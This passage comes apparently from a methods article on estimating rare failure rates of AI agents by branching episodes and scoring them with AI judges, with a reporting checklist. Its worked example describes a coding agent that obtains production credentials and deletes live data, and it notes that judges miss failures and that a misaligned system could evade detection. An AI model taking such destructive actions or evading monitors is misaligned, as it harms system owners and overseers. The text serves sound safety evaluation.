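The exponent γ controls how strongly the sample favours high scores. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. At γ = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1, because a few violations with low scores, and therefore very large weights, dominated the estimate.

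The labelled transcripts should come from the branched test itself, because a judge may make more errors on risky material. Dobi and colleagues report that false alarms at Pinterest usually fall close to the policy's line and are rarely harmless content. Continuations from credentials states probably contain many such borderline cases, for instance when the agent deletes a test database with a similar name. The tester should therefore measure f separately for the branched continuations and the ordinary episodes.

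Some judges miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge of agents that carry out transactions over several turns caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect. If a judge with recall that low reports defects in 10% of cases, the true rate is between 29% and 56%, depending on how many of its flags are wrong. With a recall of 0.2, 1,000 continuations without a flag show only that the failure rate is below 1.5%, compared with 0.3% for a perfect judge. If the recall is unknown, they put no upper limit on the failure rate.

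A tester can estimate r by planting transcripts of known failures, but the estimate applies only to the kinds of failure planted. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm in ways that evade detection. So if the failure is a deletion, the judge should check the database as well as the transcript.

### A checklist for authors and readers

| What the author should publish | What a reader can learn from it |
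| --- | --- |
| The branching rule, number of runs, stopping rule and judge's instructions, with the date on which the author fixed each | If any of them changed after the first results, the test is a search, and its rate needs confirming with new episodes. |
| The estimate from every independent repeat of the test, including zeros | The spread between repeats shows the real error. A mean far above the median suggests that a few repeats dominate. |
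| The number of distinct original episodes behind the failures | Failures that share a prefix are not independent, so this number is a better guide to the strength of the evidence than the number of failures. |
| The largest weights, and the estimate without the largest contribution | If the estimate changes greatly, it depends on one or two lucky or unlucky episodes. |
| A branched estimate and a direct count of a commoner failure | A disagreement points to a fault in the restore, the weights or the code. |
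| How many flagged and unflagged transcripts people read, and how often they overruled the judge | The reader can tell whether false alarms or missed failures could account for the result. |
| The model version, tasks, users and tools, and the source of the prefixes | The rate applies only under these conditions. If another model wrote the prefixes, it may not apply to the tested model's own work. |

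Fixing the analysis in advance can leave a paper with a less impressive main result, as happened to Williams and colleagues, whose forecasts did not beat an assumption of no change on the score they had chosen beforehand.

A branched estimate can depend heavily on a small number of ancestors or large weights. Bréhier and colleagues show one test in which all 20 final trajectories descended from two ancestors. In the simulation with two channels, the 1,000 highest of six million estimates contributed about three quarters of the average when the score was horizontal position, and about a quarter when it was distance from the start. In the branched test of the coding agent, two credentials states produced four and six deletions, and leaving out the second state would cut the estimate from 0.02% to 0.008%.

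A fault that looks minor when the method is tested on a more common failure can be serious for rarer ones. Bréhier and colleagues deliberately mishandled ties in their splitting algorithm. For an event with a probability of 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, which they confirmed with 600 million direct simulations, the faulty version gave 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, about half the right answer. For an event with a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, the same fault made the estimate 86 times too low. A tester who finds a clear twofold discrepancy should find its cause before estimating rarer events.

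The discrepancy must be clear, because direct counts are also uncertain. Ten failures in 10,000 runs are compatible with any rate from 0.05% to 0.18%. For the coding agent, a suitable event might be any command sent to the live system. If the original episodes continued past their snapshots, the tester can count these commands there without any extra runs.

The conditions of a test are easy to lose when people quote its result. The ChatGPT rates in the study by Williams and colleagues cover only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They exclude business accounts, temporary chats, the API and any conversation with a file attached. Williams and colleagues accordingly describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled. For the coding agent, a complete statement might read:

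"We ran 1,000 episodes of this version of the agent on our internal deployment tasks, with a simulated user. The agent obtained production credentials in 20 episodes, and we ran 50 continuations from each of those 20 states. Ten continuations, all from two of the states, deleted live data, and a person confirmed each deletion. We estimate that the agent deletes live data in 0.02% of episodes on these tasks, with a standard error of 0.014 percentage points. We saw no deletions without credentials, but such deletions could occur in up to 0.3% of episodes."
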